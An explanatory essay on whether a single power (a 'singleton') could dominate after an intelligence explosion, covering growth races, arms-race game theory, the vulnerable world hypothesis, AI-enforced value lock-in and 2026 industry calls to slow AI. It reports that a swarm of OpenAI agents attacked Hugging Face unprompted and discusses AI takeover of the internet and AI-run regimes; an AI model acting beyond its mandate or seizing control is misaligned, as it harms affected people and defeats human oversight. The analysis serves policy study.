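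Forethought finds diffusion, the spread of technology from leaders to followers, the most convincing objection. If American companies had the best AI, they would have abundant mental labour, but most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials would still be in other countries. The most profitable course would be to sell AI services abroad. The AI might, for example, tell German workers how to build robots with their existing machines, and those robots could then build more robots in Germany. American companies would compete fiercely for such deals, and a government that stopped them would make its own country poorer in the short run.

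Forethought therefore concludes that a leading country probably could outgrow the world, but only through a large, coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. It thinks a group of countries might keep technology from authoritarian rivals by extending today's export controls on AI chips. It thinks a small group that had seized power within the leading country might also stop the technology from spreading, if obedient AIs ran much of the government and economy. The commenter on LessWrong is more confident, and thinks even a small nation could outgrow everyone else if it had a large enough head start in the intelligence explosion and nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo. This claim depends heavily on the last two conditions, since attack and embargo are what a small nation would have most reason to fear.

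A single company would find it even harder to gain sole control. Forethought imagines a company first gaining a monopoly on the best AI, perhaps by automating its research before anyone else and buying most of the world's AI chips. Before a competitor caught up, it would then have to acquire more physical capital, such as factories and machines, than the rest of the world combined. The world's productive capital is worth about $400 trillion. If the company started with $1 trillion and had nine months, its capital would have to double every month to reach $512 trillion. Forethought had estimated that capital would take about a year to double soon after the arrival of human-level AI, and at that rate the company would have less than $2 trillion after nine months. Forethought adds in a later note in the article that the scenario is more plausible if the company first goes through a software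 intelligence explosion, because it would then have much better technology. Even so, a government would have to let the company acquire enormous industrial power without intervening.

### Rivals who act early

Forethought deliberately leaves out military intervention, but a country that expects to become powerless has a strong reason to intervene. Such a country fears that the leader will use its AI to threaten the country's survival, which *Demonstrating Restraint* calls "trampling". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect rivals to consider sabotage or missile strikes on data centres, and they doubt that any developer could currently withstand an attack by a well-equipped state.

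Rivals would struggle to know when to act. In the example with a three-month delay and r = 1.5, the leader is 1.56 times as capable as its rival after a year, compared with 1.28 times if growth is exponential. The noise in today's benchmarks could easily hide that difference. With r = 1.5, the leader is twice as capable after about 17 months and ten times as capable less than six months later. A government that waited for clear evidence might therefore have little time left to act, but acting early could start a war over a lead that was never going to matter. Bostrom noted in 2005 that trying to prevent a singleton can be costly and risky, as can trying to create one by force.

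A leader that knows this has reasons to hide its progress, to reassure its rivals or to move quickly. Large data centres and power plants are harder to hide because they are visible from space, so a rival can often tell that a project is growing even if it can't tell how capable the project's AI has become.

### Using the advantage and keeping it

Even a leader that could take control might choose not to. The United States did not use its nuclear monopoly to conquer the Soviet Union, partly because of the harm a war would have done. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that human organisations hold back because they dislike large gambles, are unsure how strong they are, and have members who disagree. Forethought adds that many Americans would object to shutting other democracies out of trade and making the world poorer just to dominate it.

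Bostrom thought these restraints might not apply to an AI. An AI seeking as many resources as possible might accept a gamble that no elected government would take, and its copies might not disagree with each other. Threats that work on people could also fail, since an AI has no cities or children. But it would still need chips and electricity, so it would have something to lose unless it could protect or replace them.

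Control also has to outlast the lead that produced it. If the technology has a limit, followers eventually reach it too, and an advantage that rests only on better technology disappears. The leader would have to use its temporary advantage to obtain something more permanent. It could forbid others to develop dangerous technologies and enforce the ban. Forethought discusses another option, claiming resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured most of the rest while it was ahead would remain dominant even after everyone had the same technology.

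A country might need to be dominant already to claim most of the solar system's resources. One with 60% of world output might be able to claim only 60% of them, especially if others saw what was at stake and claimed their own shares. That would preserve its majority but not give it sole control. Forethought leaves open whether being first in space brings a larger advantage.

An alliance that gained control could also split, because a majority of its members could exclude the rest. Suppose a hundred people have equal shares of the economy. Fifty-one of them could trade only with one another and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the other 25, and so on. Members who foresaw this might refuse to start. Forethought thinks a shared ideology could hold such an alliance together, or that AI might let the members make promises they could not break. A single country could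 avoid this problem more easily, because its government could prevent part of its own economy from breaking away.

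## What a singleton would prevent and what it would put at risk

Bostrom thinks a good singleton would be worth having because it could solve problems that may be unsolvable while many independent powers remain at the top. A bad one could do more lasting harm than any bad government so far, because nobody outside it could repair the damage.

### How rivals end up where none of them wants to be

Suppose two rival states each have an income of 100, and weapons cost 20. If only one state arms, it can take 40 from the other by threatening it.

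| | B restrains itself | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | 100 each | A gets 60, B gets 120 |
| **A arms** | A gets 120, B gets 60 | 80 each |

Whatever B does, A gains 20 by arming. A gets 120 instead of 100 if B restrains itself, and 80 instead of 60 if B arms. The same is true of B, so both arm and get 80, although each would have got 100 if neither had armed. This coordination failure can happen even if neither government is aggressive or stupid. Promises don't help much, since a state still gains 20 by breaking its promise.

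An authority above both states could solve the problem by reliably fining either state more than 20 for arming. Neither state would then arm, so the authority would never have to collect the fine. But it would need the power to collect it from the stronger state.

The Cold War is the obvious real case. As Bostrom recounts in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the two superpowers together had about 70,000 nuclear warheads at the peak in 1986. Both sides accepted the danger, and eliminating most of the weapons could have saved more than ten trillion dollars, but decades of effort produced only limited disarmament.

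Fear of attack can be enough to start a war. From the mid-1960s, each superpower could expect some of its missiles, especially those on submarines, to survive a surprise attack. Bostrom asks what would have happened if submarines had been easy to track and a first strike had been fairly safe. If a government would lose nothing under peace, 10 units by striking first and 100 by being struck first, it would prefer peace. But if it put the chance of an attack above 10%, it would do better to strike, and each government would know that the other was making the same calculation.

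### The race for the stars

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, applied similar reasoning to space. He supposed that settlers travel from star to star, build a colony at each stop and launch new ships from there, and that nobody can enforce a claim to a star before reaching it. The settlers at the leading edge will then be the ones whose habits give the highest average speed, whatever else they care about, because anyone who pauses to enjoy a place falls behind.

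For example, if stops are 10 light-years apart and ships travel at half the speed of light, each trip takes 20 years. Settlers who spend 80 years at each star then advance 10 light-years a century, while those who spend only 30 years advance 20. After a thousand years the slow settlers are 100 light-years out and the fast ones 200, so the fast settlers have reached eight times as much space and got to nearly every star first. The "burning" in the title refers to burning each system's resources, and if burning more makes the ships faster, the settlers who burn the most will lead.

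A singleton could prevent this by allotting the stars before anyone left. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), Hanson wrote that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. He thought that without coordination, evolutionary selection would predict their behavior fairly well.

Competition may destroy less than the model suggests. In a 2012 post on his blog Reflective Disequilibrium, Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term effects of AI, imagined two neighbouring civilisations. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with happy people, and the Locusts want only to spread. Shulman argued that patient Eudaimonians could send out ships as fast as the Locusts do and wait to create happy people in each system until the next ships have left. They would lose very little by waiting, provided they could defend the systems they had claimed.

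*Space races*, a paper from the Future of Humanity Institute, gives another reason for doubt. Hanson's settlers make short hops, so selection acts on many generations of colonies. If ships can cross very long distances directly, settlement takes few generations and only limited resources. Competition would then have much less time to eliminate settlers who care about anything but speed.

### Evolution without anyone to enjoy it

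Competition could also change what kinds of minds exist. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom considered a population of uploads that can copy themselves. In one scenario, uploads find it profitable to hand over more and more of their thinking to standard software, until what remains is productive but no longer conscious. In another, the survivors are conscious but do nothing except work. Humour, art and play may have spread among our ancestors partly because they signalled a healthy and clever mind. An employer who could test an upload's abilities directly would not need such signals.

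Bostrom offered these scenarios as possibilities, to show that evolution will not necessarily lead somewhere we would like. They require only a small difference in growth. If joyless workers start as 1% of the population and multiply 1% faster per generation than everyone else, they become the majority after about 460 generations. That would take humans over 11,000 years, but software that copies itself every week would take about nine years.

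Someone who values art could respond as Shulman's Eudaimonians do, by competing as hard as anyone now and enjoying art later. This works better in a race to settle space, which ends once every star is claimed, than in an economy where competition never ends and they may never get to enjoy art.

A singleton could impose a tax that cancelled the joyless workers' growth advantage. Bostrom describes this more generally as reshaping the population's fitness function, the rule that determines which kinds multiply. A country that imposed the tax alone would fall behind countries that didn't.

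### Losing control without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control of their future even if no AI rebelled and no government seized the world. Kulveit and colleagues observe that economies, states and cultures have served people tolerably well partly because they needed people. Firms needed workers and customers, and governments needed taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do the work better and more cheaply, firms and ministries that replace people will gain an advantage over those that don't, so most will be under pressure to do the same.

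A government that raises most of its money from AI companies has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them, a pattern already seen in some states that live off oil revenue. The losses also reinforce one another. Companies that no longer depend on workers can spend their money lobbying for laws that make it even easier to do without them. All of this could happen even if every AI did exactly what its owner asked.

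The argument's weak point is its assumption that people will not use their power while they still have it. They could, for example, vote to tax the machines and share the proceeds. Norway has had large oil revenues for decades and is still a democracy, though it had strong institutions before it found the oil. Kulveit and colleagues think that societies that held back would lose out to competitors, and that people would become less able to correct the trend as it went on, though nobody knows how fast that would happen.

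A singleton would only partly solve this problem. It could end the rivalry that pushes each state to automate, but a world government might also stop needing its citizens, who would then have no other country to move to.

### The vulnerable world

All these dangers involve people or groups who compete. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* adds a danger that could come from a handful of people who aren't trying to win anything. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

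Bostrom's main example is a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Physicists did not know in advance that a bomb would need several kilograms of material that is very hard to make. If bombs had been easy to make, governments could hardly have kept the method secret or confiscated every piece of glass, and many cities would have been destroyed.

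The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially where national security is at stake.
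- People and governments have the usual wide range of motives, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

The last group is small, but Bostrom thinks it plausibly includes more than one person in a million. In a world of eight billion, one in a million is 8,000 people. If each of them could destroy a city, police who stopped 99% of them would still miss 80. To expect fewer than one destroyed city, the police would have to stop about 99.99%. Bostrom therefore calls for preventive policing far beyond anything that exists. In his sketch of it, everyone wears a collar with cameras and microphones, AI monitors the recordings, and officers step in when something looks suspicious. At $140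 per person, this would cost roughly 1% of world output each year.

Changing people's motives would reduce this kind of risk surprisingly little. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of would-be destroyers might cut it by only 5% or 10%. A new weapon might let one person kill a million people, a billion or everyone, and we can't tell in advance which. In the worst cases one destroyer is enough, so having 4,000 of them instead of 8,000 would make little difference.

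Policing alone wouldn't solve the problem of the safe first strike, because the dangerous actors there are states. It might even make matters worse, since the bloodiest wars have depended on governments that were good at taxing and conscripting their own people. Bostrom therefore calls for global governance strong enough to stop any state, though its scope could be quite narrow. On his argument, a dominant superpower that could impose a solution in an emergency would be enough in theory, whether or not anyone thought it legitimate.

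Even a perfect singleton would not protect against every black ball. If a physics experiment carried a hidden risk of destroying the planet, but the best available calculations indicated that it was safe, a united world would still run it.

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, was sceptical that technology is pushing the world in this direction and warned about the drawbacks of relying too much on governance. The absence of a black ball so far does not settle the matter, because a civilisation that had drawn one would probably not be around to discuss it.

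Bostrom argues against governments waiting until they see a black ball to build such a system, because the warning might be as short as a few days or hours, while worldwide surveillance would take many years to set up. But a system kept ready for an emergency could also be misused.

### One failure for everyone

Bostrom's own main objection to a singleton is that it puts all the eggs in one basket. This raises the chance that all of humanity falls under tyranny at once, even if the expected share of people under tyranny stays the same. Suppose a world divided into ten equally populous states, each with a 10% chance of becoming a tyranny in the next century, and a world government with the same 10% chance. On average, a tenth of humanity ends up under tyranny in both cases. But the chance that all ten states become tyrannies together is only one in ten billion if their failures are independent.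 Real states copy one another, as the spread of fascism between the world wars showed, so the true figure would be much higher, though still far below 10%.

What matters, then, is what happens after a state fails. In a divided world Bostrom expects several processes to limit the damage:

- More successful states overtake the failed one, and may intervene in it or invade it.
- Some of its people leave.
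- Inventions made elsewhere eventually reach it.
- Reformers and rebels inside it can point to a better example abroad.

The main objection in the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* is that nobody could emigrate to escape one. People can now "vote with their feet" against a bad government, but they would have nowhere to go if a singleton governed the world. The article also predicts that global elections would worsen a familiar problem of democracy, that voters know little about what they are voting on.

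The economist Bryan Caplan examined the worst case in *The Totalitarian Threat*, a chapter in a 2008 book on global catastrophic risks. In a preview on Econlib (2005), he pointed out that the main totalitarian regimes did not last long. Hitler's fell to foreign armies, and in the Soviet Union and China the killing or the control eased after Stalin and Mao died. Caplan asked whether such regimes are bound to be short-lived or the world has been lucky.

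Caplan argued that a totalitarian regime lasts only if each leader hands over to someone equally committed. But while freer countries exist, the regime has to let its future leaders learn from them or fall dangerously far behind. What they learn tends to weaken their faith in the system. A world government would remove this dilemma, because there would be no other countries to learn from or fall behind. Caplan therefore named movement towards world government as the main political danger, and anything that helps to solve the problem of succession as the main technological one.

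On Econlib (2008), Caplan gave a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last for a thousand or more, though he admitted that this involved guesswork. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile from the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, points to serious obstacles. Such a regime would first have to dominate much of the world, and then eliminate outside competitors, resistance at home and ordinary social change. Three past regimes are far too few to test Caplan's estimate, and neither Stalin nor Mao had a machine that could govern after his death.

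### How values could be locked in

Lock-in means that values or institutions become so stable that later generations cannot change them. *What is lock-in?* quotes a stricter definition from the physicist Jess Riedel, under which an AI singleton's values are locked in if they do not change over time.

The writer Holden Karnofsky had relied on lock-in when he argued that this could be the most important century in history. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, he admitted that his treatment of it was "pretty hand-wavy" and had no in-depth technical report behind it. Lukas Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman later wrote one, *AGI and Lock-In* (2022). They assume that people have built AI that can do all the mental work of humans, and that its makers can give it the goals they intend. The argument then goes like this:

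1. **Copied goals.** Past rulers could leave only written instructions, and later judges and officials reinterpreted them. An institution run by AI could store a complete mind that understands the goals. When a new situation made the instructions unclear, it could run the stored copy and ask.
2. **No succession.** The AI systems in charge don't age or die. If one wears out, an exact copy replaces it, so no new generation of leaders can lose its faith.
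3. **Error correction.** The institution keeps many copies in different places and compares them regularly. It does the same with AI systems that have learned on the job, and resets those whose goals have shifted.
4. **Surveillance and enforcement.** AI systems can watch for resistance and act as police and soldiers. The regime then no longer depends on large numbers of people who might refuse an order.
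5. **No outside threat.** If the institution is more powerful than everyone else together, nobody can overthrow it. Copies in distant places would survive natural disasters.

Finnveden and colleagues conclude that such an institution could probably pursue its goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

The third step is strong when errors are random. Suppose a digit in a stored file has a one in a thousand chance of changing between checks. With three copies and a majority vote, the chance that the vote gives the wrong value is about three in a million. With nine copies, it is about one in eight trillion. But a majority vote can't fix a flaw that every copy shares. If all the AI systems had the same hidden weakness, one unforeseen event could make them all go wrong at once.

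For a regime to have a 90% chance of lasting a million years, its chance of collapse in any one year has to stay below about one in ten million. No institution has shown reliability anywhere near that, and nobody could test for it in advance. A regime that lasted only ten thousand years would be much easier to build, though, and the difference would not matter in practice to the people living under it.

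Lock-in is more of a danger after an intelligence explosion than during it, because each successor built during the explosion brings another small risk that the goals will change. Once capability levels off, the institution can stop building successors and keep copying itself.

Locking in a value is not always a mistake, and most people would be glad if slavery could never return. But a world government that had locked in respectable European opinion in 1700 would have preserved slavery, and its founders would have been as sure of their values as opponents of slavery are today.

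### Smaller singletons and looser cooperation

Defenders of a singleton can reply that it might enforce only a few rules about weapons and leave everything else to its members. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton could deliberately maintain a variety of societies inside it, so that people could still move between them and learn from one another's mistakes. A federation of this kind would preserve much of what the Cato Institute fears losing.

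A singleton with limited powers would be hard to keep limited, because an authority that can overpower its strongest member in a dispute about weapons can also do so in one about taxes or religion. If the members keep enough force to resist tyranny, they can also resist legitimate orders, and the world no longer has a singleton. Dividing power within the central authority would help, as it does within countries, but courts and parliaments can fail too.

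The technology that makes lock-in possible might also limit a singleton's power. If AI enforced the rules, the founders could have it built to enforce nothing else, and no politician could expand its powers later. But the founders would have to get the limits right the first time, because any mistakes in them would be just as permanent.

Critics of the lock-in argument can reply that a singleton's values might drift anyway. Human members would have to pass their values on to their children, who may not adopt them unchanged, and even AI systems that learn from experience may change in ways that nobody notices. Drift makes permanent tyranny less likely, but it is an equally strong reason not to trust a singleton, since a good one could go bad without any enemy causing it.

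Opponents of a singleton have to explain how a divided world would deal with arms races and the other problems a singleton would prevent. Part of the answer is that states deal with each other repeatedly. Suppose the two states in the first example face the same choice every year, and each will arm permanently once the other does. A state that arms first gains 20 in the first year and then loses 20 in every later year. If both states care enough about the future, each does better by not arming, and no authority has to enforce restraint.

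This solution works only if the states can see what their rivals are doing and will have a later chance to retaliate. If arming first gave one side a decisive strategic advantage, the other would never get that chance. Agreements between many countries are also harder to police than agreements between two.

Independent governments have a mixed record of cooperating on global dangers. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they almost completely phased out the main chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Treaties have helped limit the number of nuclear-armed states to nine, and nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but those nine states still have their weapons.

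Bostrom himself recommends partial measures for some dangers. For example, laboratories could check the backgrounds of staff who work with dangerous germs, and a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order so that nobody else needed a machine for it. Such measures require no singleton and would be useful even if the vulnerable world hypothesis were false. They would not protect against a weapon made from materials that everybody has at home.

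### What has to be compared

Someone choosing between the two dangers would need at least four estimates:

- how likely a divided world is to suffer a catastrophe that a singleton would have prevented and looser cooperation would not;
- how likely a singleton is to be bad and to stay bad;
- how likely the attempt to create one is to cause a war;
- how bad each of these outcomes would be, since permanent tyranny and extinction are different losses.

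The estimates depend on the kind of singleton and how it forms. A federation that states join voluntarily after long negotiation is less likely to start out as a tyranny than the rule of one company or general who won a race. Arguments for such a federation therefore don't support rule by the winner of a race.

The benefits and risks of a singleton depend partly on when it forms. There is a reason to wait, because a divided world can unite later but a locked-in singleton can't be undone. The strength of that reason depends on the risks in the meantime. Suppose a singleton created now has a 10% chance of going permanently wrong, and another century of learning how to design one would cut this to 5%. If a permanent failure and a catastrophe in the divided world are equally bad, waiting is better as long as the chance of such a catastrophe during that century is below about 5%.

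## Whether competition makes superhuman AI unstoppable

Vinge believed that if the Singularity was possible, nobody could prevent it. He wrote in 1993 that progress towards it would continue even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it". His argument that a ban only lets someone else get there first has four steps:

1. Each advance in automation gives a compelling economic, military or even artistic advantage to whoever has it.
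2. Those who give up an advance cannot stop everyone else from taking it.
3. A ban therefore changes who gets the advance first, but not whether anyone gets it.
4. A series of such advances leads to superhuman minds, so somebody will build them.

Vinge states step 1 explicitly but assumes step 2. Step 2 holds only while no body can bind all the competitors. A singleton could bind them by definition, so Vinge's claim of inevitability depends on there being no singleton. An agreement with only some of a singleton's powers would also make step 2 fail, provided it covered everyone able to build a superhuman machine and its members could detect and stop a breach.

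How hard that would be depends on how much computing power such a machine needs. If it takes a data centre with 100,000 specialised chips, the agreement has to bind a few governments and perhaps a dozen companies. If a home computer is enough, it has to bind everybody, which would take something like the worldwide surveillance Bostrom imagined for a vulnerable world. The first situation could turn into the second. If algorithmic efficiency keeps tripling every year, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today will take about 400 in five years. A ban for a few years is therefore much easier to enforce than a permanent one.

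Vinge cites Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* as an example of a fictional law against thinking machines. In the novel, the ban is a religious commandment that has lasted for thousands of years and that nearly everyone in a galactic empire accepts. This resembles the universal moral code that Bostrom counts as a possible singleton. Vinge's objection hardly applies to it, because there is almost nobody outside the code who could get ahead.

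Step 1 is also doubtful for the final advance. A government that was sure a machine would kill everyone would see no advantage in building it first. But the advances come one at a time and nearly all of them are useful, so a government could keep pursuing them without knowing which would be the last safe one.

### A race in which caution costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model of how this kind of competition affects safety. It works as follows:

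- There are n teams. Each has a capability that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ (mu).
- Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI.
- The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins. If e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

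A high µ means skill matters much more than cutting corners. The teams end up at a Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own safety level.

Suppose there are two teams, µ is 1.5, e is 1, and nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. The equilibrium safety level is µ/(e × n), or 0.75, so the risk of disaster is 25%. The teams stop there because cutting safety slightly further would bring no net gain. If one team cut its safety level by 0.01, its chance of winning would rise by 0.01/1.5, or about 0.0067. Winning is worth 0.75 to it, so it would gain 0.005. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases a disaster would now be 0.01 more likely, so it would also lose 0.005.

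With five teams, each wins only a fifth of the time. A team's own safety level matters only if it wins, so the loss from the same cut is only 0.002, while the gain at a safety level of 0.75 is still 0.005. All five therefore keep cutting until the level reaches 0.3, where the risk of disaster is 70%.

The formulas give these risks of disaster for µ = 1.5:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
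|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 25% | 70% | 0% | 40% |
| Only its own capability | 50% | 75% | 33% | 58% |
| Everyone's capability | 52% | 75% | 30% | 54% |

Teams do best when they don't know any team's capability, including their own. A team that knows only its own capability will take risks if it is weak, and sometimes every team is weak. When all capabilities are public, the size of the leader's lead limits how careful it can be. With e = 1, the leader's safety level equals the gap between its capability and the runner-up's, up to a maximum of 1, and with two teams that gap averages only 0.5.

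Halving the enmity between teams lowers the risk in every case and makes public knowledge slightly safer than private knowledge. Adding teams usually raises the risk, but Armstrong and colleagues found that it can lower the risk if skill matters enough and each team knows only its own capability, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that took risks.

The model doesn't test Vinge's claim because it assumes his conclusion. In the model, no team can stay out of the race and someone always builds the AI, so competition affects only how dangerous the AI is. The model also assumes that all safety work slows a team down, though some safety work, such as making an AI follow instructions reliably, also improves the product.

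Even so, if both teams in the first example agreed to complete safety, the risk would disappear and each would still win half the time. Each would then be tempted to cut its safety level slightly, so someone would have to check that both kept the agreement. In the model, an inspector would help by reporting how careful a team is, but could do harm by revealing how capable it is. In practice it is hard to report on one without revealing the other, and Armstrong and colleagues admit that keeping capabilities secret can make it harder to build trust.

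### What people have given up before

States and scientists have held back from some technologies without a world government to force them.

**Human cloning** became a serious prospect in 1997, when Scottish researchers announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned from an adult cell. Dozens of countries banned the cloning of people, though a 2005 United Nations declaration against it was not binding and the United States never passed a federal ban. Nobody is known to have cloned a person, even though Chinese researchers cloned monkeys in 2018. But a clone takes as long to grow up as any other child and would be no more capable than the original, so a country that abstains loses almost nothing. Vinge's step 1 doesn't hold for cloning, so cloning is a poor test of the rest of his argument.

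A related case suggests that a norm can fail quickly when someone does see an advantage in breaking it. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies, although scientists widely agreed that it was too early to try. A Chinese court sent him to prison, but only after the babies had been born.

**Biological weapons** come closer to what Vinge had in mind. The United States gave up its programme in 1969, and a treaty that took effect in 1975 banned the development and stockpiling of such weapons but had no inspectors. As Vinge would have predicted, a rival carried on. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly expanded its programme until tens of thousands of people worked on it. It gained little, because germs are hard to control in war and its enemies had nuclear weapons. A country would gain much more from an AI that could do most scientific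 and military work.

Nuclear testing is the most encouraging case for an agreement. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to test only underground. A 1996 treaty bans all nuclear explosions, but it has not entered into force because several countries that must ratify it, including the United States and China, haven't. Yet in the twenty years after India and Pakistan tested in 1998, only North Korea is known to have set off a nuclear explosion.

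The nuclear powers could stop testing without losing much because they already had weapons that worked, after about 2,000 tests between them. Instruments in other countries can also detect an underground explosion because it shakes the ground, but an outside observer can't see whether the chips in a data centre are training a new model or answering customers' questions. AI companies also depend on better models for their income, whereas nuclear explosions were not sold to the public.

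These cases show that competitors can hold back when there is little to gain or when cheating is easy to see. The potential gains from advanced AI are large, and a secret training run is harder to detect than a bomb, so Vinge's argument is stronger for AI than for any of these three cases.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

In July 2026 more than a thousand people in the AI industry signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to help slow the development of the most advanced AI. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, judged that the evidence supported the letter's claim that AI research was moving rapidly towards full automation. Pethokoukis (2026), in *FP! Week In Review #43*, saw the letter as a sign that companies recognised their collective action problem. He did not expect them to slow down for long unless the government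 acted, and he doubted that it would, partly because of competition with China.

OpenAI slowed down on its own in August. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, it paused part of the training of models intended for release for two weeks while it made its research systems more secure, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold. Its competitor Meta was speeding up, according to the headline.

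Then, on 12 September, the head of Anthropic called for a slower pace across the industry. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over much of the internet. He proposed three steps:

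1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this whatever others did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

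These steps address Vinge's unstated premise almost directly. The first makes promises checkable, and the other two extend them to more competitors. None would create a singleton, and Amodei was not asking anyone to stop. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he would accept a slowdown only if it did not let China overtake the United States and its allies. He wanted to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips.

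According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed with the call to slow down and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also endorsed the call, but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead hold back new capabilities from the public. That would protect the public from some misuse but would not slow the feedback loop inside the companies.

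Even companies willing to hold back their products face a legal obstacle, because a promise between competitors to do so can look like a cartel. Amodei acknowledged that, for this reason, some kinds of coordination would need government support. *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) advises companies on how to reduce this legal risk.

The United States and China reacted to a proposed AI slowdown much as Vinge would have expected. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected it, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". China's state-run Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance.

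They did take smaller steps. In September the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, along with further talks, and leading American companies signed a voluntary White House accord that encourages outside checks. A hotline could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack. But it doesn't limit what either country builds, and a company can leave a voluntary accord when a competitor pulls ahead.

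### Anthropic's waiting period

Amodei went further on 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he outlined a law for the companies that build the most advanced models. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the law would require risk assessments, independent tests and embedded evaluators. Regulators could block the training or use of models that exceeded certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety, though he proposed no figures for those levels. A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help develop the next one, except for safety work.

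Anthropic adopted a shorter wait of 14 days as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and paused the general release of new frontier models. Anthropic used the time partly to fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

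A waiting period sets a minimum for Ord's generation time. That rules out a vertical asymptote, but growth could still be very fast if the wait were short. Suppose each round doubled capability and took no time apart from the wait. A 14-day wait would allow 26 doublings a year, or growth of about 67 million times, while a 60-day wait would allow six, or 64 times. Today, rounds also take months of training, so the difference between these waits would matter much only if the rest of the process became very fast.

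Outsiders can't easily tell whether Anthropic is keeping its promises. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical post on a personal blog, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original training date or will see the new one. The company also decides which research counts as safety work and so is exempt from the wait. The post's author believes that Anthropic moved something, because the company had mentioned a delay of more than a month in its prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. But Anthropic had released two models ten days before it went public. Embedded evaluators could settle some of these doubts if they were free to publish what they found.

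According to *AI #196*, OpenAI proposed a different kind of check, which was to pace the industry using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. It published figures on how its own models' perplexity had improved and asked other companies to do the same. The race model gives a reason for caution, since rivals could use such figures to judge how close the race is before any agreement restrains them.

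### Whether one country can slow down alone

Vinge's argument suggests that if American companies slow down, Chinese ones will get there first. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* questions this because Chinese companies make much of their progress by following American ones. The article compares them to a cyclist who rides close behind the leader to avoid the wind. It estimates that China is six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if it couldn't follow.

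If American companies delay their releases, their followers also have to wait for new models to learn from. ChinaTalk therefore argues that release delays would probably preserve the American lead and might widen it. Restricting the chips or automated research that American companies use would shrink their lead but probably not eliminate it.

A complete stop would have a different effect from a slowdown. Chinese companies could use everything already known to close the gap, then continue with their own ideas and fewer chips. They would move more slowly than before, but they would eventually pass a competitor that had stopped. So Vinge's argument may hold for a permanent halt by one country but not for a slowdown. The estimates also depend on how much China has learned by following so far, and its companies might invent more if they had to.

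Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that researchers need many years to become confident they can align a superintelligence, that the American lead is far too short for this, and that an agreement with China is therefore probably required. He would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show that it was serious, and then negotiate. If China was determined to race anyway, the United States would resume research, going as slowly as it could without losing. Unlike the ban Vinge dismissed, this proposal includes a plan for what to do if someone else carries on.

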